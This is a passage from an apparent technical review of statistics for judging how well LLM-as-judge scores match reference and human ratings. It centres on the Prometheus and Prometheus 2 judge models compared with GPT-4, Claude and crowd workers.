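Correlations compare the pattern of scores, so they don't change if the judge adds a constant to all its scores or squeezes them evenly towards the middle. Suppose people score five responses 2, 3, 4, 5 and 3, and a judge scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2. Every judge score is one point too low, but the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 1. They are also 1 if people give 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 and the judge gives 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, even though the judge's scores span only two points and the people's span four. The table also includes measures that can detect these errors.

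| Measure | A point too low | Squeezed towards 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson, Spearman and $\tau_b$ | 1 | 1 |
| Mean signed error | −1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 0.8 |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| Cohen's kappa, quadratic weights | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.65 | 0.82 |

The mean signed error is the average of $m_i - h_i$, and the mean absolute error is the average of $|m_i - h_i|$. The signed error gives the direction of a constant offset, but it is 0 in the second column because errors in opposite directions cancel.

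Exact agreement can be high by luck if both raters give mostly 4s. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed share of exact matches. $P_e$ is the share to expect if each rater kept their own mix of scores but handed them out at random. This plain version counts 4 against 5 as just as bad as 1 against 5. The weighted version suits rubric scores better, because it counts a disagreement by its size. With quadratic weights, meaning squared differences, it comes down to

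$$\kappa_w = \frac{2\,s_{hm}}{s_h^2 + s_m^2 + (\bar h - \bar m)^2}$$

where $s_{hm}$ is the covariance of the two sets of scores and $s_h^2$ and $s_m^2$ are their variances, all computed by dividing by $n$. If the averages and the spreads are equal, this is just Pearson's $r$. Any gap between the averages or the spreads makes the bottom larger and $\kappa_w$ smaller. Lin's concordance coefficient, which some papers report instead, is the same quantity apart from small-sample details.

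Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can weight disagreements by their size, and it works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. Elangovan and colleagues warn that alpha was designed to check whether human raters are reliable. It assumes that raters are interchangeable, and its chance correction is meant for random errors, whereas a judge model's errors tend to be systematic. Alpha can still describe how far a judge model's ratings are from people's, but a threshold for acceptable human agreement doesn't automatically apply to a model.

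Large offsets occur in practice. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares a judge model's scores with the average scores of 16 human experts on a five-point scale. For the quality of an answer's justification, one of the criteria, the Spearman correlation was 0.915, but the judge's average was 3.30 and the experts' was 4.45. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found offsets in the other direction for two small open models that had no special training as judges. On a scale of 0 to 100, LLaMA-3-8B scored responses 23 points higher than people on average, and Qwen2.5-7B scored them 9.5 points higher. Their mean absolute errors were 27.7 and 18.6 points. The responses were mostly poor, since they all came from GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019.

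A judge can correlate better with human ratings than another judge does and still agree with them less. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 language models score 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right, and compared their scores with those of three human experts. Jamba Mini 1.7 had a higher Pearson correlation than the much smaller Gemma 3 1B (0.645 versus 0.614) but a lower average kappa (0.50 versus 0.56). The two measures ranked the top judges in nearly the same order, probably because a three-point scale with a reference answer leaves little room for a judge to be consistently harsh.

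If a researcher only wants to know which of two models writes better answers, a judge that scores both a point too low does no harm. The offset matters if the scores decide which answers pass. *BenGER* (2026), which covers the grading of legal exams in German, adds a separate kappa for pass/fail decisions, because a judge can follow the examiners' grades closely overall and still fail the wrong candidates.

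Kappa can be near zero despite high agreement when nearly all responses get the same score. Suppose two raters each give 97 of 100 responses a 5 and the other three a 4, but choose different responses for the 4s. They agree on 94% of the responses. Chance alone would produce slightly more agreement, so kappa is −0.03, and Pearson is also −0.03. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which uses a judge model to check summaries of court rulings, reports a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.13 and a Pearson correlation of 0.17 for one heavily skewed criterion. For such data, showing the counts is better than showing any single coefficient.

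### How the spread of quality changes a correlation

The same judge, making errors of the same size, gets a high correlation on responses of very mixed quality and a low one on responses of similar quality. To see why, suppose the judge's score is the human score plus a random error. If $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the human scores and $\sigma_e$ that of the errors, then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_h}{\sqrt{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

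If the errors have a standard deviation of one point and the human scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, $\sigma_h$ is 1.41 and $r$ is 0.82. With the same errors, if half the human scores are 3 and half are 4, $\sigma_h$ is 0.5 and $r$ falls to 0.45, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

Range restriction matters when comparing Prometheus's results across test sets. Its in-domain test set has equal numbers of responses written for each score from 1 to 5, so the scores are widely spread by design. Prometheus 7B reached a correlation of 0.847 on that set with unseen rubrics and 0.457 on Vicuna Bench. For range restriction alone to explain the drop, GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench would need a standard deviation of about 0.46, less than that of an even mix of 3s and 4s. Such a narrow spread seems unlikely for responses from four different chatbots, so Prometheus probably also makes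 larger errors on Vicuna Bench.

In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models questions from a Japanese national school assessment. Two of the researchers marked the open-ended answers as right or wrong, and so did GPT-4o. The correlation between the models' human and GPT-4o marks was 0.899 in science, 0.600 in mathematics and zero in Japanese.

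In science, human graders gave the models scores from 30% to 90%. Japanese had only four open-ended questions, and eight of the eleven models scored exactly 25%, which was also the average. A model with an average score adds nothing to the numerator of Pearson's formula, so only the other three affect it. Human graders gave GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37.5% and Gemma 3 12B 0%. GPT-4o gave all three 0%, so their contributions cancel and the correlation is zero. Without the two open-weight models in the set, the correlation is −0.598.

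The narrow range only partly explains the Japanese result, because GPT-4o and people also disagreed. GPT-4o marked every Japanese answer from six models as wrong, while people accepted at least some answers from five of those models. But the coefficient doesn't measure how well GPT-4o marks Japanese, since two models can move it from 0 to −0.6. The figure for science also needs care, because GPT-4o's marks there were on average ten percentage points lower than people's.

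Researchers can also widen the range of scores, deliberately or not. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 questions people had asked chatbots, and compared its scores with stored reference scores. With four serious answers to each question, the correlation was 0.47. When he added a fifth answer from a model told to be unhelpful, the correlation rose to 0.82, though the judge was no better at telling the serious answers apart. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people rated 300 samples deliberately chosen to cover low, middle and high judge scores, and the paper warns that this raises its agreement figures.

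### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

A pooled correlation takes all the scored responses together, whichever prompt they answer. A within-prompt correlation compares only responses to the same prompt, and then averages over prompts. If $N$ models each answer $M$ prompts, and $c$ is any of the three coefficients, the two are

$$c_{\text{pooled}} = c\big(\{(h_{ij}, m_{ij})\}_{\text{all } i,j}\big), \qquad c_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c\big(\{(h_{ij}, m_{ij})\}_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

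where $i$ stands for the model and $j$ for the prompt. The first can be high when the second is zero. Take a hard question that all four models answer badly and an easy one that they all answer well:

| Prompt | People's scores | Judge's scores | Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard question | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0 |
| Easy question | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 0 |
| Both together | all eight | all eight | 0.90 |

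The judge correctly scores the answers to the hard question lower than the answers to the easy one, but its scores don't show which answer to either question is best. Someone could use this judge to find the topics a chatbot handles badly, but using it to choose between four drafts of a reply would be no better than choosing at random.

Landesberg's data has a milder form of this pattern. He subtracted each prompt's average from the scores and correlated what was left, which differs slightly from averaging separate correlations but serves the same purpose. The correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.47 for the pooled scores. About 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts. Given those shares, differences between answers to the same prompt contribute only about 0.06 of the 0.47.

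When the judge's scores decided which of the four answers to keep, the choice brought 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. The judge picked the best answer 32% of the time, against 25% for chance. Ties were partly to blame. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different ones, and two answers to the same prompt got the same score in two thirds of cases. Asked directly which of two answers was better, on 7,000 pairs, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21% with separate scores. (That set included some easy pairs, which raise both figures.)

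Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) give a clear method for computing within-prompt correlations in *RubriX*, a paper on a new judge model. They group responses by prompt and criterion, so one group might be 16 summaries of the same news article scored for coherence. In each group they compute Spearman and $\tau_b$ between the judge's scores and people's, skipping groups that have fewer than three responses or in which either rater gives every response the same score. They average the results over the groups for each criterion, then over the criteria in each category, then over categories, so that a criterion with many prompts doesn't dominate.

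The judge's score in this protocol is the average of the rubric's levels, weighted by the model's probability for each one, $\sum_k p_k k$. Such scores rarely tie, so the skipped groups are mostly those where people saw no difference between the responses. If the judge output only whole numbers, the rule would also skip prompts where people saw a difference but the judge gave every response the same score, the loophole Deutsch and colleagues found. Results for such a judge should therefore include the number of skipped groups alongside the average.

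Correlations computed within small groups are also very rough. On BiGGen Bench, a group has only about four responses. If the judge swaps two neighbours in an otherwise perfect order of four, Spearman falls from 1 to 0.8 and Kendall from 1 to 0.67. These correlations are therefore only informative when averaged over many prompts.

A study by Gao and colleagues, however, gives a reason to pool the scores. It compared twelve ways of computing a correlation with human scores (the three coefficients, each with four ways of grouping the scores) on six datasets and 32 automatic metrics. It tested how well each way tells two metrics apart and how consistently it ranks the metrics across two random halves of the prompts. Pooled Pearson did best on both tests. Its rankings for the two halves had a Kendall correlation of 0.774, compared with 0.768 for within-prompt Pearson and 0.485 for the worst method,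 Spearman on each system's average scores.

Pooled Pearson is only very slightly more stable than within-prompt Pearson. A judge's ability to recognise hard prompts is stable, so it makes pooled figures more repeatable, but it doesn't help the judge choose between two answers to the same prompt. Pooled Pearson is a sensible default for comparing judges in general, but within-prompt Pearson is the relevant measure for a judge that will make such choices.

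### How uncertain a correlation is

A correlation from a sample of responses would come out differently on another sample. The usual 95% confidence interval uses a transformation due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. Since $r$ can't exceed 1, its errors are lopsided when it is high. The transformation stretches the scale so that the errors follow roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, whatever the value of $r$:

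$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{interval for } r: \ \tanh\!\left(z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The function $\tanh$ turns the two ends back into correlations.

| Case | $r$ | $n$ | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A high correlation on 45 items, the size of the first Prometheus test with people | 0.90 | 45 | 0.82 to 0.94 |
| Prometheus 7B on Vicuna Bench | 0.457 | 320 | 0.37 to 0.54 |
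| GPT-4o in science, eleven models | 0.899 | 11 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
| GPT-4o in mathematics, eleven models | 0.600 | 11 | 0.00 to 0.88 |
| GPT-4o in Japanese, eleven models | 0 | 11 | −0.60 to 0.60 |

The standard error $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ is for Pearson correlations. For Spearman correlations, a common adjustment uses $\sqrt{1.06/(n-3)}$ instead, which makes the interval about 3% wider on the transformed scale.

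Fisher's formula assumes that both sets of scores follow a bell curve and that the responses are independent of each other. Neither assumption holds for most evaluation sets, and the true uncertainty is often larger than the formula suggests. Tiwari estimated intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples from the data, with repeats, and recomputing the correlation each time. For Qwen2.5-7B's correlation of 0.340 on 300 responses, the bootstrap interval was 0.18 to 0.49, compared with 0.24 to 0.44 from Fisher's formula.

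Even that interval may be too narrow, because the 300 responses answer only 100 questions and the bootstrap resampled responses individually. Landesberg resampled whole prompts with all their responses, which accounts for the similarity between answers to the same prompt. Accounting for this can widen an interval a lot. Vicuna Bench has 320 responses to only 80 questions, and if the four responses to each question carried no more information than one, which is the worst case, the interval for Prometheus 7B would run from 0.26 to 0.61.

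Comparing two judges requires a different test because both usually score the same responses. An unusually easy sample therefore raises both correlations, and the difference between them can be real even when their confidence intervals overlap. Gao and colleagues used a permutation test. For each response, they randomly either swapped the two judges' scores or left them in place, then recomputed the difference in correlation. If a thousand repetitions rarely produce a difference as large as the original, the original difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

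## How closely do its scores match GPT-4's?

On responses from ordinary chatbots, Prometheus matches GPT-4 only loosely. The 13B model's scores have a Pearson correlation of about 0.47 with those of GPT-4-0613, the version from June 2023. On Feedback Bench, the in-domain test set, the figure is 0.86. In the first Prometheus paper, Kim and colleagues report all three coefficients:

| Evaluation set | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
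| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback Bench, rubrics from the training data | 0.861 | 0.858 | 0.776 |
| Feedback Bench, new rubrics | 0.860 | 0.858 | 0.771 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.466 | 0.429 | 0.346 |
| MT Bench | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.341 |
| FLASK | 0.467 | 0.455 | 0.345 |

According to the abstract, the comparison covers 1,222 rubrics and four benchmarks, but 1,050 of the rubrics and 2,000 of the 2,360 test items belong to Feedback Bench. The evidence on other chatbots' responses comes from the remaining 172 rubrics and 360 test items.

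### What the Feedback Bench labels mean

On Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and FLASK, GPT-4 produced the reference scores by reading and scoring each response. On Feedback Bench, the reference score is the target score GPT-4 used when writing the response, so a judge model does well by inferring that target.

The prompt told GPT-4 not to use the rubric's keywords in the response, but the response can still reveal the target score in other ways. Suppose a rubric on politeness describes a 2 as "mostly curt, with one courteous phrase". When asked for a 2, GPT-4 might write a curt reply with a single "please". A judge trained on 100,000 such responses can learn to treat a lone "please" as the sign of a 2, even if GPT-4 would give the same reply a 1 or a 3 without knowing the target.

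GPT-4's own results fit this explanation. When it graded the responses without knowing the targets, its correlation with them was only about 0.74, well below even that of Prometheus 7B. In the Prometheus 2 paper, Kim and colleagues report correlations of 0.788 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and 0.882 and 0.898 for the two versions of Prometheus 2. If the test measured agreement with GPT-4's judgement, GPT-4 would be unlikely to score below all of these models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in the first paper that Prometheus had an advantage from training on similar data, and that comparing GPT-4's grades with its targets makes GPT-4 appear less consistent.

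They don't report how well Prometheus matches the scores that GPT-4 gave these responses without knowing the targets. The two known correlations leave a wide range of possibilities. If $r_{PT}$ is Prometheus's correlation with the targets and $r_{GT}$ is GPT-4's, the correlation between Prometheus and GPT-4 must lie between

$$r_{PT}\,r_{GT} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{PT}^2)(1-r_{GT}^2)}$$

On the new rubrics, the judge's scores and GPT-4's have correlations of 0.860 and 0.743 with the targets, so their correlation with each other could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.98. It would be 0.64 if the two sets of scores had nothing in common except their link to the targets.

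Other differences probably contribute to the drop outside Feedback Bench. Kim and colleagues point to the questions, which are long and detailed in the training data (one comes from a city planner looking for new ways to handle traffic) but often short in the other sets, such as a request to explain quantum mechanics. GPT-4 also wrote all the responses in Feedback Bench, including the deliberately bad ones, while weaker chatbots wrote those in the other sets and made mistakes of their own. The narrower spread of quality in those sets may also lower the correlations. The researchers had both Prometheus's and GPT-4's scores on Feedback Bench, so they could have compared them there to isolate the effect of the labels.

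### GPT-4's agreement with itself

A correlation of 0.47 is weak, because GPT-4's scores are not mostly noise. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-4-0613 six times on the other three sets, three times to get the reference scores and three more to measure how consistent its scores were. The table gives Pearson correlations with the reference scores.

| Judge | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
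| GPT-4-0613, further runs | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |
| GPT-4-0314 (March 2023) | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.457 | 0.293 | 0.367 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, trained on FLASK data | 0.307 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.336 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |

The square of a Pearson correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that can be predicted linearly from the other. Scores from a repeat run of GPT-4-0613 predict 86% of the variation in its original scores on Vicuna Bench, 91% on MT Bench and 70% on FLASK. Scores from Prometheus 13B predict about 22% on each. Replacing GPT-4-0613 with Prometheus therefore changes the scores far more than running GPT-4-0613 again or going back to the March version of GPT-4.

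Fine-tuning still helped a great deal. Llama-2-Chat 13B's scores had no useful relation to GPT-4's on MT Bench before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model, Prometheus 13B, matched GPT-4's scores more closely than either GPT-3.5 Turbo or a Llama model five times its size did on all three sets.

Because the FLASK-trained model leads on FLASK, Kim and colleagues conclude that training directly on the target dataset may be the best way to get a judge for one task. The evidence is weak, because the lead almost disappears with the other coefficients. Spearman is 0.451 for the FLASK-trained model and 0.455 for Prometheus, and Kendall is 0.349 and 0.345. The FLASK-trained model seems better only at judging how far apart the responses are, not at ranking them.

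Both models are also far below the 0.835 that GPT-4 reached against itself. Training on FLASK's own rubrics didn't bring a 13B Llama 2 model close to GPT-4, so unfamiliar rubrics can't be the main reason Prometheus falls short on FLASK. The underlying model's ability is a more likely reason.

### Prometheus 2 and the claimed gain of 0.2

For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues built on stronger models and used two reference raters, GPT-4-1106 (from November 2023) and Claude 3 Opus. These are the Pearson correlations:

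| Judge | GPT-4: Vicuna | GPT-4: MT | GPT-4: FLASK | Claude: Vicuna | Claude: MT | Claude: FLASK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.484 | 0.378 | 0.352 | 0.528 | 0.382 | 0.331 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.492 | 0.404 | 0.462 | 0.534 | 0.477 | 0.470 |
| Auto-J 13B | 0.351 | 0.432 | 0.430 | 0.262 | 0.375 | 0.370 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.666 | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.654 | 0.517 | 0.561 |
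| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.685 | 0.665 | 0.659 | 0.635 | 0.614 | 0.626 |
| GPT-4 and Claude with each other | 0.694 | 0.717 | 0.736 | 0.694 | 0.717 | 0.736 |

The rank correlations for Prometheus 2 are mostly a little lower. Each cell gives Spearman first and then Kendall.

| Judge and reference rater | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B with GPT-4-1106 | 0.664 / 0.543 | 0.509 / 0.390 | 0.597 / 0.476 |
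| 7B with Claude 3 Opus | 0.591 / 0.476 | 0.482 / 0.372 | 0.555 / 0.446 |
| 8x7B with GPT-4-1106 | 0.660 / 0.559 | 0.669 / 0.535 | 0.642 / 0.526 |
| 8x7B with Claude 3 Opus | 0.615 / 0.515 | 0.605 / 0.483 | 0.618 / 0.507 |

The larger model is clearly better on MT Bench. On Vicuna Bench, the ranking of the two models depends on the coefficient and the reference rater, so there is no good reason to prefer either.

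Kim and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that Prometheus 2 outperforms Prometheus and Auto-J "by at least 0.2 units across benchmarks" in correlation with the commercial models. Measured against the best of the three older judges in each column, the 7B model gains between 0.04 and 0.17. The 8x7B model gains between 0.10 and 0.23, exceeding 0.2 only with GPT-4 on MT Bench. The claim does hold for the 8x7B model compared with Auto-J alone, where the smallest gain is 0.23.

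The paper's introduction claims a gain of 0.2 over the other baselines on all datasets. But the gain is only 0.06 to 0.18 over one of those baselines, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the model that the larger Prometheus 2 started from. The gain over the earlier judges is still substantial, averaging 0.12 for the 7B model and 0.17 for the 8x7B model across the six columns.

Whether a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 is high depends on the comparison. The 8x7B model's correlation with GPT-4 is lower than Claude's by 0.01 on Vicuna Bench, 0.05 on MT Bench and 0.08 on FLASK. As a second rater of responses like these, the 8x7B model comes close to a large commercial model.

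The 8x7B model falls further short as a copy of GPT-4. The second paper doesn't give correlations between repeated runs of GPT-4-1106, but it gives Krippendorff's alpha for three runs, which was 0.74 on Vicuna Bench, 0.83 on MT Bench and 0.84 on FLASK. The 8x7B model's correlations are lower than these by 0.05, 0.16 and 0.18. The real gaps may be larger, because the paper says only that its results are averages over three runs. If the researchers averaged each response's scores before computing the correlations, GPT-4's agreement with itself on the same basis would be about 0.9.

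Some of the shortfall comes from randomness in the small judge. For Prometheus 2 7B, alpha over three runs was only 0.60 on Vicuna Bench, 0.53 on MT Bench and 0.60 on FLASK. Averaging $k$ scores for the same response cancels part of this noise. If $r_1$ is the correlation for a single run and $\rho$ the agreement between runs, the new correlation is about

$$r_k = r_1\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

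If the published 0.548 on MT Bench comes from a single run, averaging three scores would raise it to about 0.66. This takes three times as much computation, which matters less for a 7B model than for a commercial one.

Neither Prometheus paper gives the average difference between the judge's scores and GPT-4's, so a reader can't tell whether a 3 from Prometheus corresponds to a 3 from GPT-4. In the printed examples, Prometheus scored two points lower than GPT-4 on the puzzle about the pole's shadow and two points higher on the faulty word-counting program.

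### What it means to imitate one version of GPT-4

GPT-4's grading changed between versions. Scores from the March and June 2023 versions correlated at 0.833, 0.857 and 0.785 on the three sets, 0.05 to 0.10 below the June version's agreement with itself. Kim and colleagues also tested a "recent" GPT-4, which matched the June version about as well as the June version matched itself. This was probably the June version under its general name, since OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists "gpt-4" as an alias for GPT-4-0613.

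The GPT-4 version matters less for a judge that agrees with GPT-4 as weakly as the first Prometheus does. Prometheus 13B's correlations with the June and November versions were 0.466 and 0.492 on Vicuna Bench, and 0.467 and 0.462 on FLASK. On MT Bench the correlation fell from 0.473 to 0.404, but the two experiments also had different output length limits, so the change of version may not be the cause.

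Prometheus 13B's scores matched Claude's slightly better than GPT-4-1106's on all three sets, although Claude had no part in training Prometheus. Prometheus 2 matched GPT-4-1106 better, but only by 0.01 to 0.06, even though GPT-4-1106 wrote the pairwise comments in its training data. If these judges had mainly learned GPT-4's peculiarities, they should match GPT-4 much better than Claude, so they seem to have learned mostly something that strong models have in common. Part of this may be a shared bias, such as favoring long answers. The reference answers may also make the scores more similar, since every judge was given the same ones.

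### The reference models have been retired

By December 2026, all the commercial models that supplied or checked these reference scores had left their makers' standard services for developers.

| Model | Role in the Prometheus papers | Retirement date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | Second reference rater for Prometheus 2 | 5 January 2026 |
| GPT-4-0314 | Comparison between GPT-4 versions | 26 March 2026 |
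| GPT-4-1106 | Main reference rater for Prometheus 2 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4-0613 | Reference rater for the first Prometheus | 23 October 2026 |

The GPT-4 dates come from OpenAI's page. In April 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-4-1106 again for shutdown in October, but a developer replying to the *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's forum pointed out that it had been unavailable since March. Batista (2026) reports in *Fim de uma era* that the October shutdown of GPT-4-0613 went ahead. The Claude 3 Opus date comes from Anthropic, whose paying chatbot subscribers can still use the model. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access to a model after its shutdown.

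Researchers can't ordinarily get a GPT-4-0613 score for a new response, so anyone extending a table of scores from 2023 needs a substitute. Prometheus 2 is one option, but a large model may match GPT-4's scores more closely. Claude matched GPT-4-1106 better than either version of Prometheus 2 did on all three sets. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as the substitute for GPT-4-0613, but this is general advice to developers and doesn't show that the two give similar grades. Researchers could test the candidates by having them grade responses that already have stored GPT-4 scores.

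No single model has taken over as the reference rater in 2026. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts on rubric items to train and test small judges. Like those for Prometheus, its results measure how well a small model reproduces a larger one's labels. According to OpenAI, the last versions of GPT-4o available to developers will shut down on 14 January 2027.

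*SLMJury* (2026) avoids this problem by using two large models that anyone can download, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B, as reference raters on MT Bench. The small and large models get identical prompts, so differences in wording don't affect the comparison. Other researchers can keep copies of both reference models and rerun the test years later if they have the hardware.

Some researchers who use a commercial model as the judge now check it against people. *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Fine-Tuning in Code-Related Tasks* (2026) compares the average of five GPT-5 Mini runs with human ratings of 200 items. GPT-5 Mini's ratings of whether a text covered the necessary content were about 0.8 points lower than people's. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.74 between GPT-5 Mini and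 people, and 0.72 between GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 Mini on 11 December 2026.

*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) averages the rubric scores of four judge models, so the result depends less on any one of them. Paramasivam and Rajkumar test their judge against human scores. They also list GPT-4 for comparison, but they copied its correlations from a 2023 paper.

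## How closely do its scores match those of people?

The best-known figure for Prometheus is a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with human scores, slightly above GPT-4's 0.882. On larger sets of human scores, the correlations are much lower, at 0.449 for the same model and between 0.455 and 0.555 for the two versions of Prometheus 2. Much of the difference probably comes from which responses people scored and how they scored them.

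### The 45-item study

For the first Prometheus paper, Kim and colleagues paid nine crowd workers $50 each to review 45 items from Feedback Bench, Vicuna Bench and MT Bench. The researchers picked the items at random but left out mathematics and coding. For each item, a worker scored the response from 1 to 5 on the item's rubric, chose the better of two judge models' comments, and explained why they rejected the other. Three workers compared Prometheus with GPT-4, three compared Prometheus with GPT-3.5, and three compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5.

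The intervals in the table come from Fisher's formula.

| Judge | Correlation with people | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.897 | 0.82 to 0.94 |
| GPT-4 | 0.882 | 0.79 to 0.93 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.392 | 0.11 to 0.61 |

The study has too few items to show whether Prometheus or GPT-4 matches people better. Even in a paired test that assumed a correlation of 0.95 between the two judges' scores, the difference of 0.015 would be only about 0.7 standard errors. GPT-3.5 clearly matches people less well than either.

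The choice of items favoured Prometheus. Some came from Feedback Bench, where the even spread of scores raises any judge's correlation and the responses resemble Prometheus's training data. To explain the result, Kim and colleagues cite human error and the lack of mathematics and coding questions, on which GPT-4 is hard to beat.

The workers could probably also see the judges' scores before giving their own. A screenshot of the annotation page shows the scoring question with both comments directly below it, and each comment ends with the judge's score. Kim and colleagues told the workers to answer each question before moving on to the next, but they don't describe hiding the comments until the workers had answered the scoring question. Workers who read ahead may have given scores closer to the judges', which would raise the correlations.

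It is unclear how much this mattered. The workers can't simply have copied what they saw, because GPT-3.5's comments appeared as often as the others' and its scores correlate with theirs at only 0.392. But they may have sided with whichever comment was more convincing. One group never saw Prometheus's comments, so that group's scores would give a cleaner estimate of how well Prometheus matches people, but Kim and colleagues don't report the groups separately.

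The workers preferred Prometheus's comments to GPT-3.5's 79.6% of the time and to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time. The result against GPT-4 is weak evidence, because three people comparing 45 pairs make at most 135 choices, and 135 coin tosses would land that far from an even split about one time in twenty. Workers rejected GPT-4's comments mainly for being too general and Prometheus's mainly for being too critical. An overly critical judge may also give lower scores than people do, which a correlation wouldn't show.

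### FLASK and BiGGen Bench

Kim and colleagues tested Prometheus 2 in direct assessment on four main sets, of which only FLASK has human scores (about 2,000). The table gives each judge's correlation with these scores.

| Judge | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.348 | 0.317 | 0.236 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, not fine-tuned for grading | 0.420 | 0.386 | 0.304 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.449 | 0.398 | 0.299 |
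| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.450 | 0.374 | 0.298 |
| Auto-J 13B | 0.473 | 0.408 | 0.312 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 0.491 | 0.377 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 0.496 | 0.388 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.573 | 0.567 | 0.453 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.679 | 0.650 | 0.517 |

Prometheus 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo correlate equally well with human scores on FLASK, although their correlations were 0.5 apart in the 45-item study. GPT-4's correlation is also lower than in that study, but it dropped by only 0.20 (for a later version), compared with 0.45 for Prometheus. If the 45 items had simply been easier for judges in general, the two should have dropped by similar amounts. The items seem more likely to have suited Prometheus in particular, because some resembled its training data and the study left out the kind of coding question that FLASK includes.

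The 8x7B version of Prometheus 2 has a correlation with human scores 0.135 higher than that of Mixtral, the model it started from. The paper's comparison of results with and without reference answers makes the gain look larger because it lists Mixtral's Spearman correlation, 0.386. The two versions of Prometheus 2 are only 0.01 apart, which on 200 questions is too small a difference to show which is better.

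Kim and colleagues describe the 8x7B model as "halving the gap" between open judges and GPT-4. Measured from Prometheus 13B, the gap in Pearson correlation with human ratings shrinks from 0.230 to 0.124, or by 46%. Measured from Auto-J, which already correlated better with human ratings, at 0.473, the gap shrinks by 40%, or by 36% with Spearman. The 8x7B model is only 0.018 behind Claude 3 Opus by Pearson, but 0.071 behind by Spearman.

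On BiGGen Bench, excluding the multilingual questions, the Pearson correlation with human scores is 0.455 for Prometheus 2 7B, 0.472 for the 8x7B model and 0.599 for GPT-4-1106. Kim and colleagues report 2,840 human scores, but 695 questions with four responses each make 2,780. The researchers selected raters who agreed with GPT-4, so all three figures probably overstate how well these judges match people in general.

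Like the 7B model, the 8x7B model does worse without a reference answer. Its correlation falls to 0.424 on BiGGen Bench and 0.411 on FLASK, so its larger size doesn't make up for the missing answer.

Some of the shortfall on BiGGen Bench is noise in the judge's scores. Combining three gradings of each response raises the 8x7B model's average correlation with people's scores from 0.471 to 0.502. Five gradings raise it only to 0.503, so the rest of the shortfall isn't noise that more gradings would remove.

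### Choosing the better of two responses

There is more human data for pairwise ranking. HHH Alignment, made by Anthropic, has 221 pairs that test helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. MT Bench Human Judgment has 3,360 pairs with human votes that Zheng and colleagues collected. Auto-J Eval has 1,392 pairs and is the in-domain test set for Auto-J. The judges get no reference answers. The table leaves out pairs that people called a tie and shows how often each judge picks the response that people preferred, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

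| Judge | HHH Alignment | MT Bench Human Judgment | Auto-J Eval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral 8x7B, not fine-tuned for grading | 77.4% | 71.4% | 73.5% |
| Auto-J 13B | 75.6% | 69.1% | 76.6% |
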